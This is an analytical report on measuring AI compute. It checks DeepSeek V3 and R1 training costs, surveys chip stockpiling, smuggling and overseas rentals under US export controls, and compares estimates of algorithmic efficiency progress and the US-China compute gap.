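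Several combinations of chips and methods can lead to the same model, which makes DeepSeek's claim hard to check. To test it directly, the group would have had to buy H800s, rebuild the company's low-level chip software and see whether training sped up by the claimed factor of about 45. It judged this slow and expensive, and success would prove only that DeepSeek could have done what it described. Simulation is cheaper but also inconclusive.

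The group recommends looking at power consumption, materials and staffing instead. Power consumption is the easiest of these to quantify. If each Hopper chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, then 2,048 chips draw about 3 megawatts and 50,000 draw about 70. An analyst who knew which buildings DeepSeek used could tell from their power use which of the two chip counts was closer. Finding the buildings would be harder, because 70 megawatts is only about 0.3% of the data-centre capacity that SemiAnalysis has mapped in China. The analyst also could not use power readings to distinguish H800s from H100s, which is what the legal dispute is about.

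### Stockpiles, smuggling and rented chips

A laboratory can build up undisclosed compute, meaning chips or rented time that it uses but has not reported, in three ways. The simplest is to stockpile chips before a ban, which is legal and which High-Flyer did with A100s. The laboratory can keep using those chips after the ban begins, so an analyst who assumes that a shortage starts on the same day will expect it too early.

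Smuggling is the hardest to measure. Ferreira (2026) reports in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* that servers with the banned chip were on sale in Shenzhen in late November 2026 for up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price. The open sale suggests that sellers do not much fear the police, but the high price suggests that the smuggled supply is small compared with demand.

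The opinion piece *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) puts the value of banned Nvidia chips in Chinese hands at $10 billion. This is at best a rough guess, and the number of chips it implies depends on their price and model. At American prices for B300 servers, which normally hold eight chips each, $10 billion would buy roughly 120,000 to 140,000 B300s. At the Shenzhen price, it would buy fewer than 24,000. The number would be higher if many of the smuggled chips were older, cheaper models.

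The documented cases are tiny by comparison. Bloomberg obtained documents in which Moonshot AI, the Beijing laboratory behind the Kimi models, agreed to rent 32 B300 servers, or about 256 chips, inside China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reports that Moonshot disputes the documents. The true volume must be well above what has come to light, but these cases don't show whether it is ten times as large or a thousand.

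Renting chips abroad involves much larger numbers, and for years it was lawful. The controls governed where a chip went and who bought it, so a Chinese company could use one in Malaysia over the internet until a Commerce Department rule restricted this in November 2026. The Chinese business site Huxiu listed the largest deals in *华为芯片接连突破，国产模型四处找货* (2026). Tencent agreed to lease about 100,000 advanced chips in South-East Asia from Oracle for about $7 billion over five years. ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), an account of a Financial Times report, Tencent will also have 6,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in Indonesia through Nscale, which has about $3 billion of such contracts with Chinese customers.

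These deals and the chips in Norway add up to about 144,000 chips. That is nearly three times SemiAnalysis's figure for DeepSeek's Hopper fleet, and a B200 has more than twice the processing power of an H800. The total is only a rough guide to what Chinese laboratories can use today. Some of the chips were still on order when the reports appeared, and the total certainly leaves out other deals. ByteDance also wants its Malaysian chips partly to serve customers outside China, and Huxiu warns against treating every Chinese cloud site abroad as a training centre.

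When a contract gives only a sum of money, an analyst can estimate the number of chips from a price per GPU-hour. Tencent's lease works out at about $1.60. At that price, Nscale's $3 billion would rent about 43,000 chips for five years, but at $3 it would rent about 23,000. The estimate depends just as much on the length of the contracts.

The American government did not have a full count either. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 one of its agencies was still mapping how Chinese AI companies rented Nvidia chips overseas, and that the question had become urgent after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model.

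### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing capacity for training AI models, was one of Nvidia's biggest customers. *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026) reports that American officials have been investigating since 2024 whether the company helped Chinese customers obtain controlled chips. In November 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments said jointly that the Justice Department had taken the lead in a criminal investigation.

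On 23 November the Bureau of Industry and Security filed a rule that put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on its Entity List. American firms now need a licence to sell them anything the export regulations cover, and officials will refuse applications by default. The bureau cited a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). It did not state in the rule that any diversion had taken place. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it obeys all applicable laws, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

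Megaspeed bought a great many chips, and it would be wrong to add them all to China's total because of a stated risk, or to leave them all out because no court has ruled. Investigators would also have to establish where the chips were. If Megaspeed sent them into China, that was smuggling. If it kept them in South-East Asia and let Chinese customers use them remotely, they should be counted as rented chips, and the arrangement may well have been legal at the time.

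The listing also came at least two years after the investigation began, and Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) refers to reports that the Commerce Department had stalled it for months. Anyone relying only on official lists would have seen no sign of a problem until the end of November 2026.

### The present national gap

Estimates of the compute gap between the United States and China agree better than estimates for DeepSeek, perhaps because errors about single companies partly cancel out in a national total. *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (Institute for Progress, 2026) projects that the top five American laboratories will have about 10 times as much compute as the top five Chinese ones. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at about 9 to 1. In one of Rhodium's scenarios for the next few years, which count all the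 compute available to Chinese firms, the gap peaks at 7 to 1.

These numbers are close enough to suggest that the true ratio is not 2 to 1 or 50 to 1. But they are less independent than they look, because each one depends on an estimate of the same unreported chips. If the Chinese laboratories had 20% more compute than the Institute for Progress assumes, its ratio would fall to about 8 to 1, and if they had twice as much, it would fall to 5 to 1. A modest amount of smuggling would therefore change the ratio little, while a large volume of uncounted rentals could change it a lot. Chinese chips also matter more than they used to. Huxiu cites a forecast by the research firm Bernstein that Huawei will have more than half of China's AI chip market in 2026 and Nvidia only about 8%, so counting only Nvidia chips would now leave out most of the new supply.

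The United States leads China by much less in data-centre capacity than in AI compute. SemiAnalysis puts US capacity at 56 gigawatts at the end of 2026, about 2.3 times its figure for China. This is consistent with a tenfold gap in AI compute, because data centres also hold ordinary servers and a weaker chip can use as much electricity as a better one. The difference suggests that China is short of good chips rather than places to put them.

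The gap between two laboratories' largest training runs can be much smaller than the gap between their chip fleets. If an American laboratory has ten times as many chips as a Chinese rival but uses only a tenth of them for its largest run, the Chinese laboratory can train with half as much compute by putting half of its chips into one run. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) makes the same point about export controls, which affect a country's whole AI industry more than they affect any single run. To do that run, the Chinese laboratory has to give up some experiments and serve fewer customers, and neither sacrifice is visible in the finished model.

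## What DeepSeek's training figures measure

The figure of under $6 million for V3 estimates the cost of renting the chips for one successful training run. Much of the public argument in early 2025 treated it as the cost of building a leading AI model or dismissed it as a lie. Anyone can redo the calculation from the details DeepSeek published, and the result supports neither claim.

### From tokens to dollars

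DeepSeek started from measured chip time. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* it gives 180,000 GPU-hours for each trillion tokens, or 3.7 days on its 2,048 H800s. V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so the main stage, called pre-training, took

14.8 × 180,000 = 2,664,000 GPU-hours

DeepSeek used another 119,000 GPU-hours to extend the length of text the model could handle from about 4,000 tokens, the limit in pre-training, to 128,000. Post-training, which turns a model that continues a text into one that answers questions, took 5,000 hours. The total was 2,788,000 GPU-hours, which DeepSeek calculated would cost $5.576 million, assuming that an H800 rents for $2 an hour.

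Training on a token takes more computing when it comes late in a long text, because the model compares each token with the ones before it. The batch sizes in the report imply that the long-text stage used about 126 billion tokens, less than 1% of the total, yet it took 4% of the hours.

The hourly price is the least certain part of DeepSeek's cost estimate. At $3 per GPU-hour, the same run would cost $8.4 million. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general formulas to V3 and predicts about 2.5 million GPU-hours, only 10% below DeepSeek's count. But it assumes a price of little more than a dollar per hour, so its predicted cost is $2.9 million, roughly half of DeepSeek's. Analysts judging capability should therefore use the GPU-hours and disregard the dollar cost.

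### Checking the hours

A check needs an estimate of the work done that does not depend on DeepSeek's clock. The usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3. Dividing by the pre-training time gives the average speed of each chip:

3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP ÷ (2.664 million hours × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 343 trillion FLOP per second

That is about 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reports 38% to 43% for its largest model, so DeepSeek's claim doesn't imply unusually high hardware utilization.

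If DeepSeek had reported one million GPU-hours, its chips would have had to run at 92% of their peak, and nobody would have had reason to believe the figure. The check is weaker against a company that hides hours. If the true count were twice the reported figure, the chips would have averaged only 17% of their peak, less than half of what Meta achieved. That is possible, but it would be surprising from engineers known for getting the most out of their hardware.

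DeepSeek could also have trained V3 on more text than it reported. Anyone can confirm the number of parameters by downloading the model, but the figure of 14.8 trillion training tokens comes only from DeepSeek. Training on twice as many tokens would have taken twice the compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI models, found the figure reasonable for a model of this size and saw no evidence that DeepSeek was underreporting its costs. Meta used a similar amount of text.

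Published shares of peak speed differ even for this one run because people divide by different peaks. DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplications on 8-bit numbers, for which NVIDIA gives a peak twice as high, and the chips reached only 17% of that peak. Epoch AI got 23% because it assumed a slower version of the H800. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) later confirmed that DeepSeek had the faster version and reported that the chips reached 39% of the 16-bit peak. The paper counts 250 billion operations per token, whereas the rule of thumb gives 222 billion because it leaves out the comparisons between tokens.

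Zhao and his co-authors, who work at DeepSeek, also report that the cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, processing 14.8 trillion tokens would take 54 days, or 2.67 million GPU-hours, which is almost exactly the number in the earlier report. The agreement makes a careless error unlikely, but it is not evidence against deliberate misreporting, because both numbers come from DeepSeek.

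### The comparison with Llama

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is the best comparison for V3. It is also open-weight, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens and published its GPU-hours. The model card, reproduced on Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page, lists 30.84 million GPU-hours for the 405B model and 39.3 million for all three Llama 3.1 sizes together.

| | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
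|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 2.788 million (H800) | 30.84 million (H100) |
| Cost at $2 an hour | $5.6 million | $61.7 million |
| Training compute | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Parameters in use per token | 37 billion | 405 billion |

Meta used 11 times as many GPU-hours, but the base version of V3 still did better than Meta's model on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's tests. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this comparison when the report came out. Willison quotes him in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf* as saying that such a model was "supposed to require clusters of closer to 16K GPUs", which is about what Meta used.

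Meta's compute divided by its chip-hours comes to 342 trillion FLOP per second per chip, practically the same as V3's 343 trillion. The whole 11-fold saving in chip-hours therefore came from needing fewer operations, mainly because V3 uses so few of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek's engineering was still impressive, because it matched Meta's speed on H800 chips, whose connections Nvidia had deliberately slowed.

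V3's GPU-hours soon stopped looking unusual. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists published training times for several models, including 2.1 million H100-hours for OpenAI's gpt-oss. This open-weight model has 120 billion parameters and uses about 5 billion of them for each token. Apertus-70B, which uses all of its 70 billion parameters for every token, took about 6 million hours on Nvidia's newer H200 chips to train on roughly as much text as V3. A low number of hours is therefore not a sign of deception, and laboratories that train on the same amount of text can differ widely in the compute they need.

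### What the $5.576 million leaves out

DeepSeek stated that the figure covers only the official training run and excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers train a model with and without a feature to see whether the feature helps.

The report describes enough of these experiments to estimate the minimum compute they used. To test three of V3's techniques, DeepSeek trained pairs of smaller models, some with about 16 billion parameters on 1.33 trillion tokens and others with about 230 billion parameters on 540 to 900 billion tokens. By the same rule of six, these runs add up to about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly a fifth of the compute for V3 itself. The total would be somewhat lower if some of the comparisons shared a baseline. It covers only experiments that DeepSeek chose to write about, and a laboratory has little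 reason to describe ideas that didn't work.

Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* offers a guess that the pre-training experiments took two to four times as much compute as the reported run, or $11 million to $22 million at the same rental rate. The newsletter's author, who works on open models at the research institute Ai2, recalls fine-tuning about 1,000 versions of a model called Tülu 3 before the team was satisfied. A conventional cost estimate would have counted only one of them. The guess is informed, but it is based on experience elsewhere, not on DeepSeek's records. If it is right, the experiments alone would have taken 2,048 chips roughly four to seven months, which is another reason to think DeepSeek had more chips than that.

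DeepSeek also used other models to prepare V3's post-training data. It produced the reasoning examples with an internal version of R1 and with specialist models trained for subjects such as coding and mathematics. An older model, V2.5, wrote the answers for tasks such as creative writing, and people checked them. The cost table has no separate line for making any of these models. The 5,000 hours for post-training, worth $10,000, are much less surprising given how much of the work went into preparing the data.

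The $5.576 million figure includes part of the hardware cost, although critics often say it excludes hardware. It is based on rent, which pays for a share of the chips, the building and the electricity. At an assumed $30,000 each, 2,048 H800s would cost $61 million. If they last four years, the 57 days of training use up about $2.4 million of their value, which is well below the rent. The rent does not cover acquiring the $61 million worth of chips, and a laboratory that cannot buy or rent them cannot train the model, whatever the hourly price.

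The table does not include wages. According to Interconnects, the report has 139 technical authors, who could easily cost more than $10 million a year. DeepSeek also credits about 30 people with data annotation, and the table has no entry for collecting and cleaning the 14.8 trillion tokens.

Interconnects estimates that running DeepSeek for a year costs closer to $500 million, including chips, electricity and staff. That estimate depends heavily on the size of DeepSeek's chip fleet, which is disputed. It also covers every model the company worked on that year and the cost of serving its users, so it is not the cost of V3, nor is $5.576 million the cost of running the company.

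### Six million against a hundred million

The day after V3's files appeared, Willison wrote that it was now possible to train a "frontier-class model" for less than $6 million. This was a fair description of the final run, but people soon compared the figure with much larger ones for OpenAI's models. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic disciplines, calls V3 significantly more cost-efficient than GPT-4, whose training it puts at $50 million to $100 million. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) also compares V3's cost with about $100 million, but gives that figure for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released 14 months after GPT-4.

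OpenAI has not published GPU-hours for either model. The $100 million might cover only a final run, or the whole project, including failed experiments and salaries. Without a breakdown, nobody can compare it with DeepSeek's spending on the same basis.

Dividing $100 million by $5.576 million gives a ratio of 18, but the two figures may not cover the same expenses. If the $100 million included experiments, DeepSeek's figure should include them too. Using Interconnects' guess, that would raise it to between $17 million and $28 million and lower the ratio to roughly 4 to 6, with salaries still excluded. If the $100 million covered only GPT-4's final run, the two figures measure the same kind of cost, but for models released 21 months apart, and methods improved everywhere in that time.

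The factor of 11 against Llama is much better founded, because both companies published their GPU hours for comparable work and the Llama model is only five months older than V3. But it compares DeepSeek only with Meta, which may not have been the most efficient American laboratory. Epoch AI guessed that DeepSeek was still about six months behind the leading American laboratories in software efficiency, which would be implausible if DeepSeek could do their work for an eighteenth of the price.

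### R1's $294,000

The cost of R1 caused a similar confusion in September 2025, when the supplement to the Nature paper gave a total of $294,000. News reports often said that DeepSeek had trained R1 on 512 H800s for 80 hours, but that is only 40,960 GPU-hours, or about $82,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

The table in *DeepSeek-R1* accounts for the rest. The largest item is the training of R1-Zero, which occupied the same 512 chips for much longer. A further 5,000 GPU-hours went on creating some 800,000 worked examples for R1 to learn from. In rounded numbers:

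101,000 (R1-Zero) + 5,000 (examples) + 41,000 (R1) = 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000

More than two thirds of the reported cost of R1 was therefore spent on a different model, R1-Zero. DeepSeek was right to include that cost because it used cleaned-up answers from R1-Zero among the first examples to train R1.

The table starts from the finished base version of V3, so it excludes pre-training. A laboratory starting from nothing would have to pay for both V3's training and the reasoning training. Together they would cost about $5.9 million at the same rental rate, with the reasoning training making up only 5%. The table also omits the preparatory trials on A100s and the six smaller models that DeepSeek released alongside R1.

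The hours are plausible for this kind of work. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM*, the Chinese company MiniMax used 512 H800s for three weeks, about 258,000 GPU-hours, to train its M1 model with reinforcement learning.

Checking R1's training figures from first principles is much harder than checking V3's. Epoch AI tried before DeepSeek had disclosed any cost, and estimated the first round of reinforcement learning at about $1 million. It had to guess how many answers the model produced at each step. It used 65,536, a number from DeepSeek's previous work, and warned that this was its largest uncertainty. The true number was 512. Over all of R1-Zero's training, Epoch AI assumed nearly 100 times too many answers, but its cost estimate was only about five times too high.

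A second error had cancelled most of the first. Each answer took about 20 times as much chip time as Epoch AI had assumed, roughly 70 seconds instead of 3 or 4. R1-Zero's answers could run to tens of thousands of tokens, and a model has to write them one token at a time. Zhao and colleagues explain that a chip doing this spends much of its time fetching data from memory while its arithmetic units sit idle. Epoch AI had assumed that the chips would be about as busy as in pre-training. An analyst who knows only the number of operations can therefore be badly wrong about the chip hours for a reasoning model, and this error matters more as laboratories use more of their compute on this stage.

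## How better methods loosen the link between compute and capability

Even a correct count of DeepSeek's GPU-hours does not show how good a model those hours could produce, because laboratories keep finding ways to get the same result from less compute. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying the compute used by a factor for algorithmic efficiency. If a new method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to match a result that used to take 3 × 10²⁴, its efficiency is 3 relative to the old method, and a laboratory that uses 10²⁴ FLOP with it has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The efficiency factor depends on which older method is the baseline, and in DeepSeek's case that choice largely determines whether V3 looks like a breakthrough.

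### How fast efficiency improves

The usual figure is that the compute needed for a given result falls about threefold a year. It comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who compared 231 models from 2012 to 2023 by how well they predicted text from Wikipedia and a standard collection called the Penn Treebank. They fitted this relationship:

prediction error = A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective data)^β

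A model's effective parameters and data are the actual amounts, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the year of publication. A 2020 model therefore counts as larger, and as trained on more text, than a 2015 model with the same number of parameters and training tokens. Training compute is roughly six times parameters times tokens, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates for effective parameters and data.

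On this basis, the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means it fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar range, 2 to 6. Ho and colleagues warn that their method is unreliable over short periods and cannot separate better algorithms from better training data. The method also leaves out post-training, where R1 made its gains.

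Later estimates of algorithmic progress are mostly higher and less certain. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale and estimated sixfold progress a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looks only at the compute needed to match a level that another model has already reached. Its headline figure of 60× is a weighted average, and the author expects 20× a year.

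The newest overall estimate is in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). Anson Ho, a lead author of both earlier studies, guesses tenfold a year with post-training included, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. He cautions that his guess could easily change.

Experiments point to slower progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) retrained small models with and without the main inventions of the period and extrapolated the results to larger models. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) trained small models using the designs and text collections typical of each year from 2019 to 2025.

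| Source | Basis | Fall in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined benchmarks | 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI | Matching a level already reached | 20× | 2–200× |
| Epoch AI | Personal estimate, February 2026 | 10× | 2–50× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Extrapolated experiments, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | – |
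| Patel and Han | Small experiments, 2019–2025 | 1.6× | 1.5–1.7× |

The experiments probably give low estimates because some methods save more compute at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. At small scale, all the improvements they considered together save less than 100-fold. Extrapolated to the compute of notable models in 2023, the saving is 3,360-fold, mostly from the transformer and a better balance between model size and data. However, the extrapolation spans a wide range of scales, and Epoch AI calls it heroic.

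Better data may reduce the need for compute more than better model design does. In Patel and Han's experiments, six years of improvements in text collections cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, while six years of improvements in model design cut it by a factor of 3.7. DeepSeek described V3's design in detail but did not release its training data, so outsiders can examine only part of what made the model efficient.

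For a compute-based estimate, the width of these ranges matters more than their midpoints. After one year, the ends of Epoch AI's interval of 2 to 50 differ by a factor of 25, while the low and high estimates of DeepSeek's fleet, converted to H800s, differ by a factor of about five. Even a perfect chip count would therefore have left most of the uncertainty.

### How V3 and R1 saved compute

V3's largest saving came from its mixture of experts. The model has 61 layers, and 58 of them contain 257 small sub-networks, the experts, with about 44 million parameters each. One expert in each layer processes every token. A router scores the other 256 for each token and picks eight. The numbers work out as follows:

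stored in experts: 58 × 257 × 44 million ≈ 656 billion parameters
used for each token: 58 × 9 × 44 million ≈ 23 billion parameters

The model also uses about 14 billion parameters outside these experts for every token, which brings the totals to about 671 billion parameters stored and 37 billion used per token. If the router kept choosing the same few experts, the rest would learn little and the chips holding them would sit idle. DeepSeek therefore adds a small correction to each expert's score, lowering it when the expert is overloaded and raising it when the expert is underused.

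V3's 11-fold compute saving over Llama 3.1 405B overstates the contribution of its mixture-of-experts design, because Llama is a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token and gains some capability from the extra computation. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) collects better comparisons. An earlier DeepSeek mixture-of-experts model matched Meta's Llama 2 7B with 40% of the compute, a 2.5-fold saving, and a Google model trained about seven times faster than a dense equivalent. Gundlach and colleagues assume a factor of two. If the true figure is between two and seven, something else must explain the remaining factor of 1.6 to 5.5. Possible explanations are better data and inefficiency in Llama itself.

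Latent attention saves memory. As a language model writes, it keeps a set of numbers for every earlier token so that it need not work them out again. Llama 3.1 405B keeps 2,048 numbers per token in each of its 126 layers. V3 compresses them to 576 in each of 61 layers. At two bytes a number:

Llama 3.1 405B: 126 × 2,048 × 2 bytes ≈ 516 kilobytes per token
V3: 61 × 576 × 2 bytes ≈ 70 kilobytes per token

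For a text of 100,000 tokens, Llama needs 52 gigabytes for this purpose and V3 needs 7. An H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the compression lets the same chips serve many more users at once. It does little to reduce the cost of pre-training, but it helped with R1, whose reinforcement learning required the model to write very long answers.

DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of V3's multiplications. Compared with 16-bit numbers, they double an H800's peak speed and take half as much memory and bandwidth between chips. But rounding errors can build up over trillions of operations and ruin a training run. To limit them, DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small blocks, so that one extreme value would not reduce the precision of all the others, and added up intermediate results at higher precision. In its tests, the training error stayed within 0.25% of that of a 16-bit run.

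The last problem was the slow connections between H800 chips. A mixture of experts makes this problem worse because the experts sit on different chips, and each token must be sent to the ones the router picks. DeepSeek found that the chips would spend about as long communicating as calculating. Its engineers limited each token to four servers and had the chips calculate on one batch while the data for another was in transit. They set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to handle the traffic. Without overlapping calculation and communication, training could have taken up to twice as long.

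DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic and overlapped communication with computation to train V3 in fewer GPU-hours, which helped its H800s keep pace with Meta's H100s. Neither method reduces the number of operations, so an analyst who measures V3's training compute in FLOP will miss their effect.

R1 added a different kind of efficiency through reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which took only about 5% as many GPU-hours as training V3. Epoch AI reports that early reasoning models gained about as much on mathematics and science tests as a tenfold increase in training compute would have given them. If R1 gained anything close to that, it did so with far less additional training compute, although part of the computing burden moves from training the model to running it.

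Multiplying all these savings together would be a mistake. Gundlach and colleagues tested improvements one at a time, and multiplying the separate results suggested a 21.7-fold saving. When they combined the improvements, the saving was 7.9-fold.

### Whether V3 was on trend

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in a January 2025 essay that V3 was roughly in line with the existing trend. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes his guess that the trend was about fourfold a year. He compared V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he said had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, most of a year earlier. He expected a year of progress to cut the cost fourfold and allowed another factor of two because he considered V3 somewhat weaker, so a cost eight times lower would have been normal. By that ratio, DeepSeek's stated $5.6 million corresponds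 to an American model costing about $45 million.

Amodei had an interest in the answer, since his company competes with DeepSeek and he supports export controls. He also gave no exact cost or compute for Claude, so nobody outside Anthropic can check the comparison. The models with better documentation give different answers:

| | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Months before V3 | 5 | 21 |
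| Training compute compared with V3 | 11 times | about 6 times |
| Expected saving at 3× a year | 1.6 times | 6.8 times |
| Expected saving at 10× a year | 2.6 times | 56 times |

Compared with Llama, V3 was far ahead of any plausible efficiency trend. Cutting compute by a factor of 11 in five months would require efficiency to improve more than 300-fold a year, which is above even the top of MIRI's range. Compared with GPT-4, V3 seems roughly on trend if efficiency improves threefold a year, but far behind if it improves tenfold. This second comparison relies on outside estimates that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

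Comparing V3 with GPT-4 understates how much compute DeepSeek saved, because V3 was the better model. Estimates from Ho, Denain and colleagues can correct for this. On their scale of model capability, the original GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-4o, V3's closest rival, scores 1.77. They estimate that a gain of 0.168 takes about 2.7 times as much training compute when methods stay the same. If V3 was as good as GPT-4o, building it with GPT-4's methods would have taken about 2.7 times GPT-4's compute, or 16 times what DeepSeek used. A 16-fold saving in 21 months is about fivefold a year. The conversion from scores to compute is rough, since it relies on three families of Llama models, but the result is close to Amodei's fourfold and well within the published ranges.

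So Amodei was probably right about where V3 stood relative to the leading American laboratories, but the difference from Llama that amazed people was also real. If efficiency improves fivefold a year, a model released five months after Llama should have needed half as much compute to match it. V3 needed one eleventh, which suggests that Llama was already five or six times less efficient than the trend when Meta released it. Meta had chosen a dense design because it is easier to train without failures. Epoch AI concedes that its trend estimates can assume that all laboratories are equally efficient at any one time, which is clearly false. The gap between Meta and DeepSeek shows how much laboratories can differ.

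An analyst in the autumn of 2024 who started from Llama's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and allowed for threefold progress a year would have concluded that a model of that quality still needed 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the speed DeepSeek's chips achieved, a cluster of 2,048 H800s would have taken 13 months to do that much work. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 in less than two months. Meta's model was a misleading baseline, but it was the natural one because Meta had published its compute and the more efficient American companies had not.

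Gundlach and colleagues show that the choice of baseline can matter just as much over long periods. They consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models. The efficiency of these models relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, because the advantage of the newer design increases with scale. The same models are always twice as efficient as a dense transformer, so their efficiency growth by that measure is zero.

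### Why leaders gain as well as followers

Better methods help leaders as well as followers, so DeepSeek's success in building V3 cheaply does not mean that a lead in chips no longer counts for much. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explained this more than a year earlier. It describes an access effect, which lets a follower reach a given level of capability with less compute, and a performance effect, which lets a leader go further with the compute it already has.

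Suppose a leading laboratory trains with 10²⁶ FLOP and a follower with 10²⁵, and both adopt two successive improvements that each triple efficiency. Their effective compute, meaning the compute they would have needed to get the same results with the original methods, rises to 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the leader and 9 × 10²⁵ for the follower. The follower can now build nearly everything the leader could build at the start, but it still has a tenth of the leader's effective compute. News coverage of V3 focused on the follower's progress, partly because the leader's next model had not yet appeared.

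This reasoning depends on assumptions that Pilz and colleagues state and then relax: constant budgets, equal access to new methods, and laboratories that can use only the models they train themselves. In reality, the largest companies have increased their spending faster than anyone else and now publish little about their methods, and both widen their lead. DeepSeek published its methods, so any American laboratory could read how V3 worked and try the same techniques on a much larger fleet of chips, while DeepSeek had to work out for itself what OpenAI had done. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that some methods save more compute at larger scale, the laboratory with more chips also gains more from the same published method.

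Open weights and distillation reduce the advantage that leading laboratories get from having more compute. Open weights give a capable model to people who could never have trained it, and distillation lets a laboratory make up for missing compute by training on the outputs of a rival's model.

Leaders also lose their advantage on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model adds almost nothing and anyone can catch up. Pilz and colleagues point out, however, that a small advantage can be worth a great deal when competitors are after the same gains, as in financial trading. Their model is conceptual and does not quantify either effect.

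### Whether scarce chips slow or spur efficiency research

Engineers who cannot buy more chips have a stronger reason to economise, but they also have fewer chips for testing ideas. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese laboratories MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

Research into better methods has often needed little hardware. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute behind the experiments in each original paper. A quarter of them took negligible compute. About half would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to eight H100s, or to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. The transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine. Barnett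 concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow the discovery of new methods in rival states.

Barnett acknowledges that his figures leave out failed experiments and most of the later work of proving that an idea holds up in a large model. A larger problem is that he counts innovations without weighing how much each one helped. Half the innovations on his list may not account for half the benefit, particularly if two changes produced most of the gains up to 2023. Among the innovations that needed a meaningful amount of compute to develop, the total also grew by about 2.5 times a year. Barnett projects that developing a typical one will take 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, nearly a third of the compute for V3.

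Sanderson and colleagues asked whether new methods work without large amounts of compute. They separated methods that help at any scale, such as a better way of encoding word order, from those that help mainly in large models, such as the transformer and the mixture of experts. They then trained small language models of two sizes. The methods expected to help at any scale did so, and their combined effect matched that of using up to 3.5 times as much compute. The others made the smaller models worse and brought roughly no net gain as the models grew.

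A 3.5-fold gain is useful, which supports the view that a laboratory short of chips can keep improving. But results from two small model sizes are a narrow basis for claims about models like V3, and the most effective methods were the ones that needed scale. Sanderson and colleagues think that a mixture of experts gives its best returns above about 10²³ FLOP, and DeepSeek trained V3 with more than 30 times that amount. V3's most valuable technique may therefore have depended on having many chips, even though the model is often cited as proof that clever engineers can do without them.

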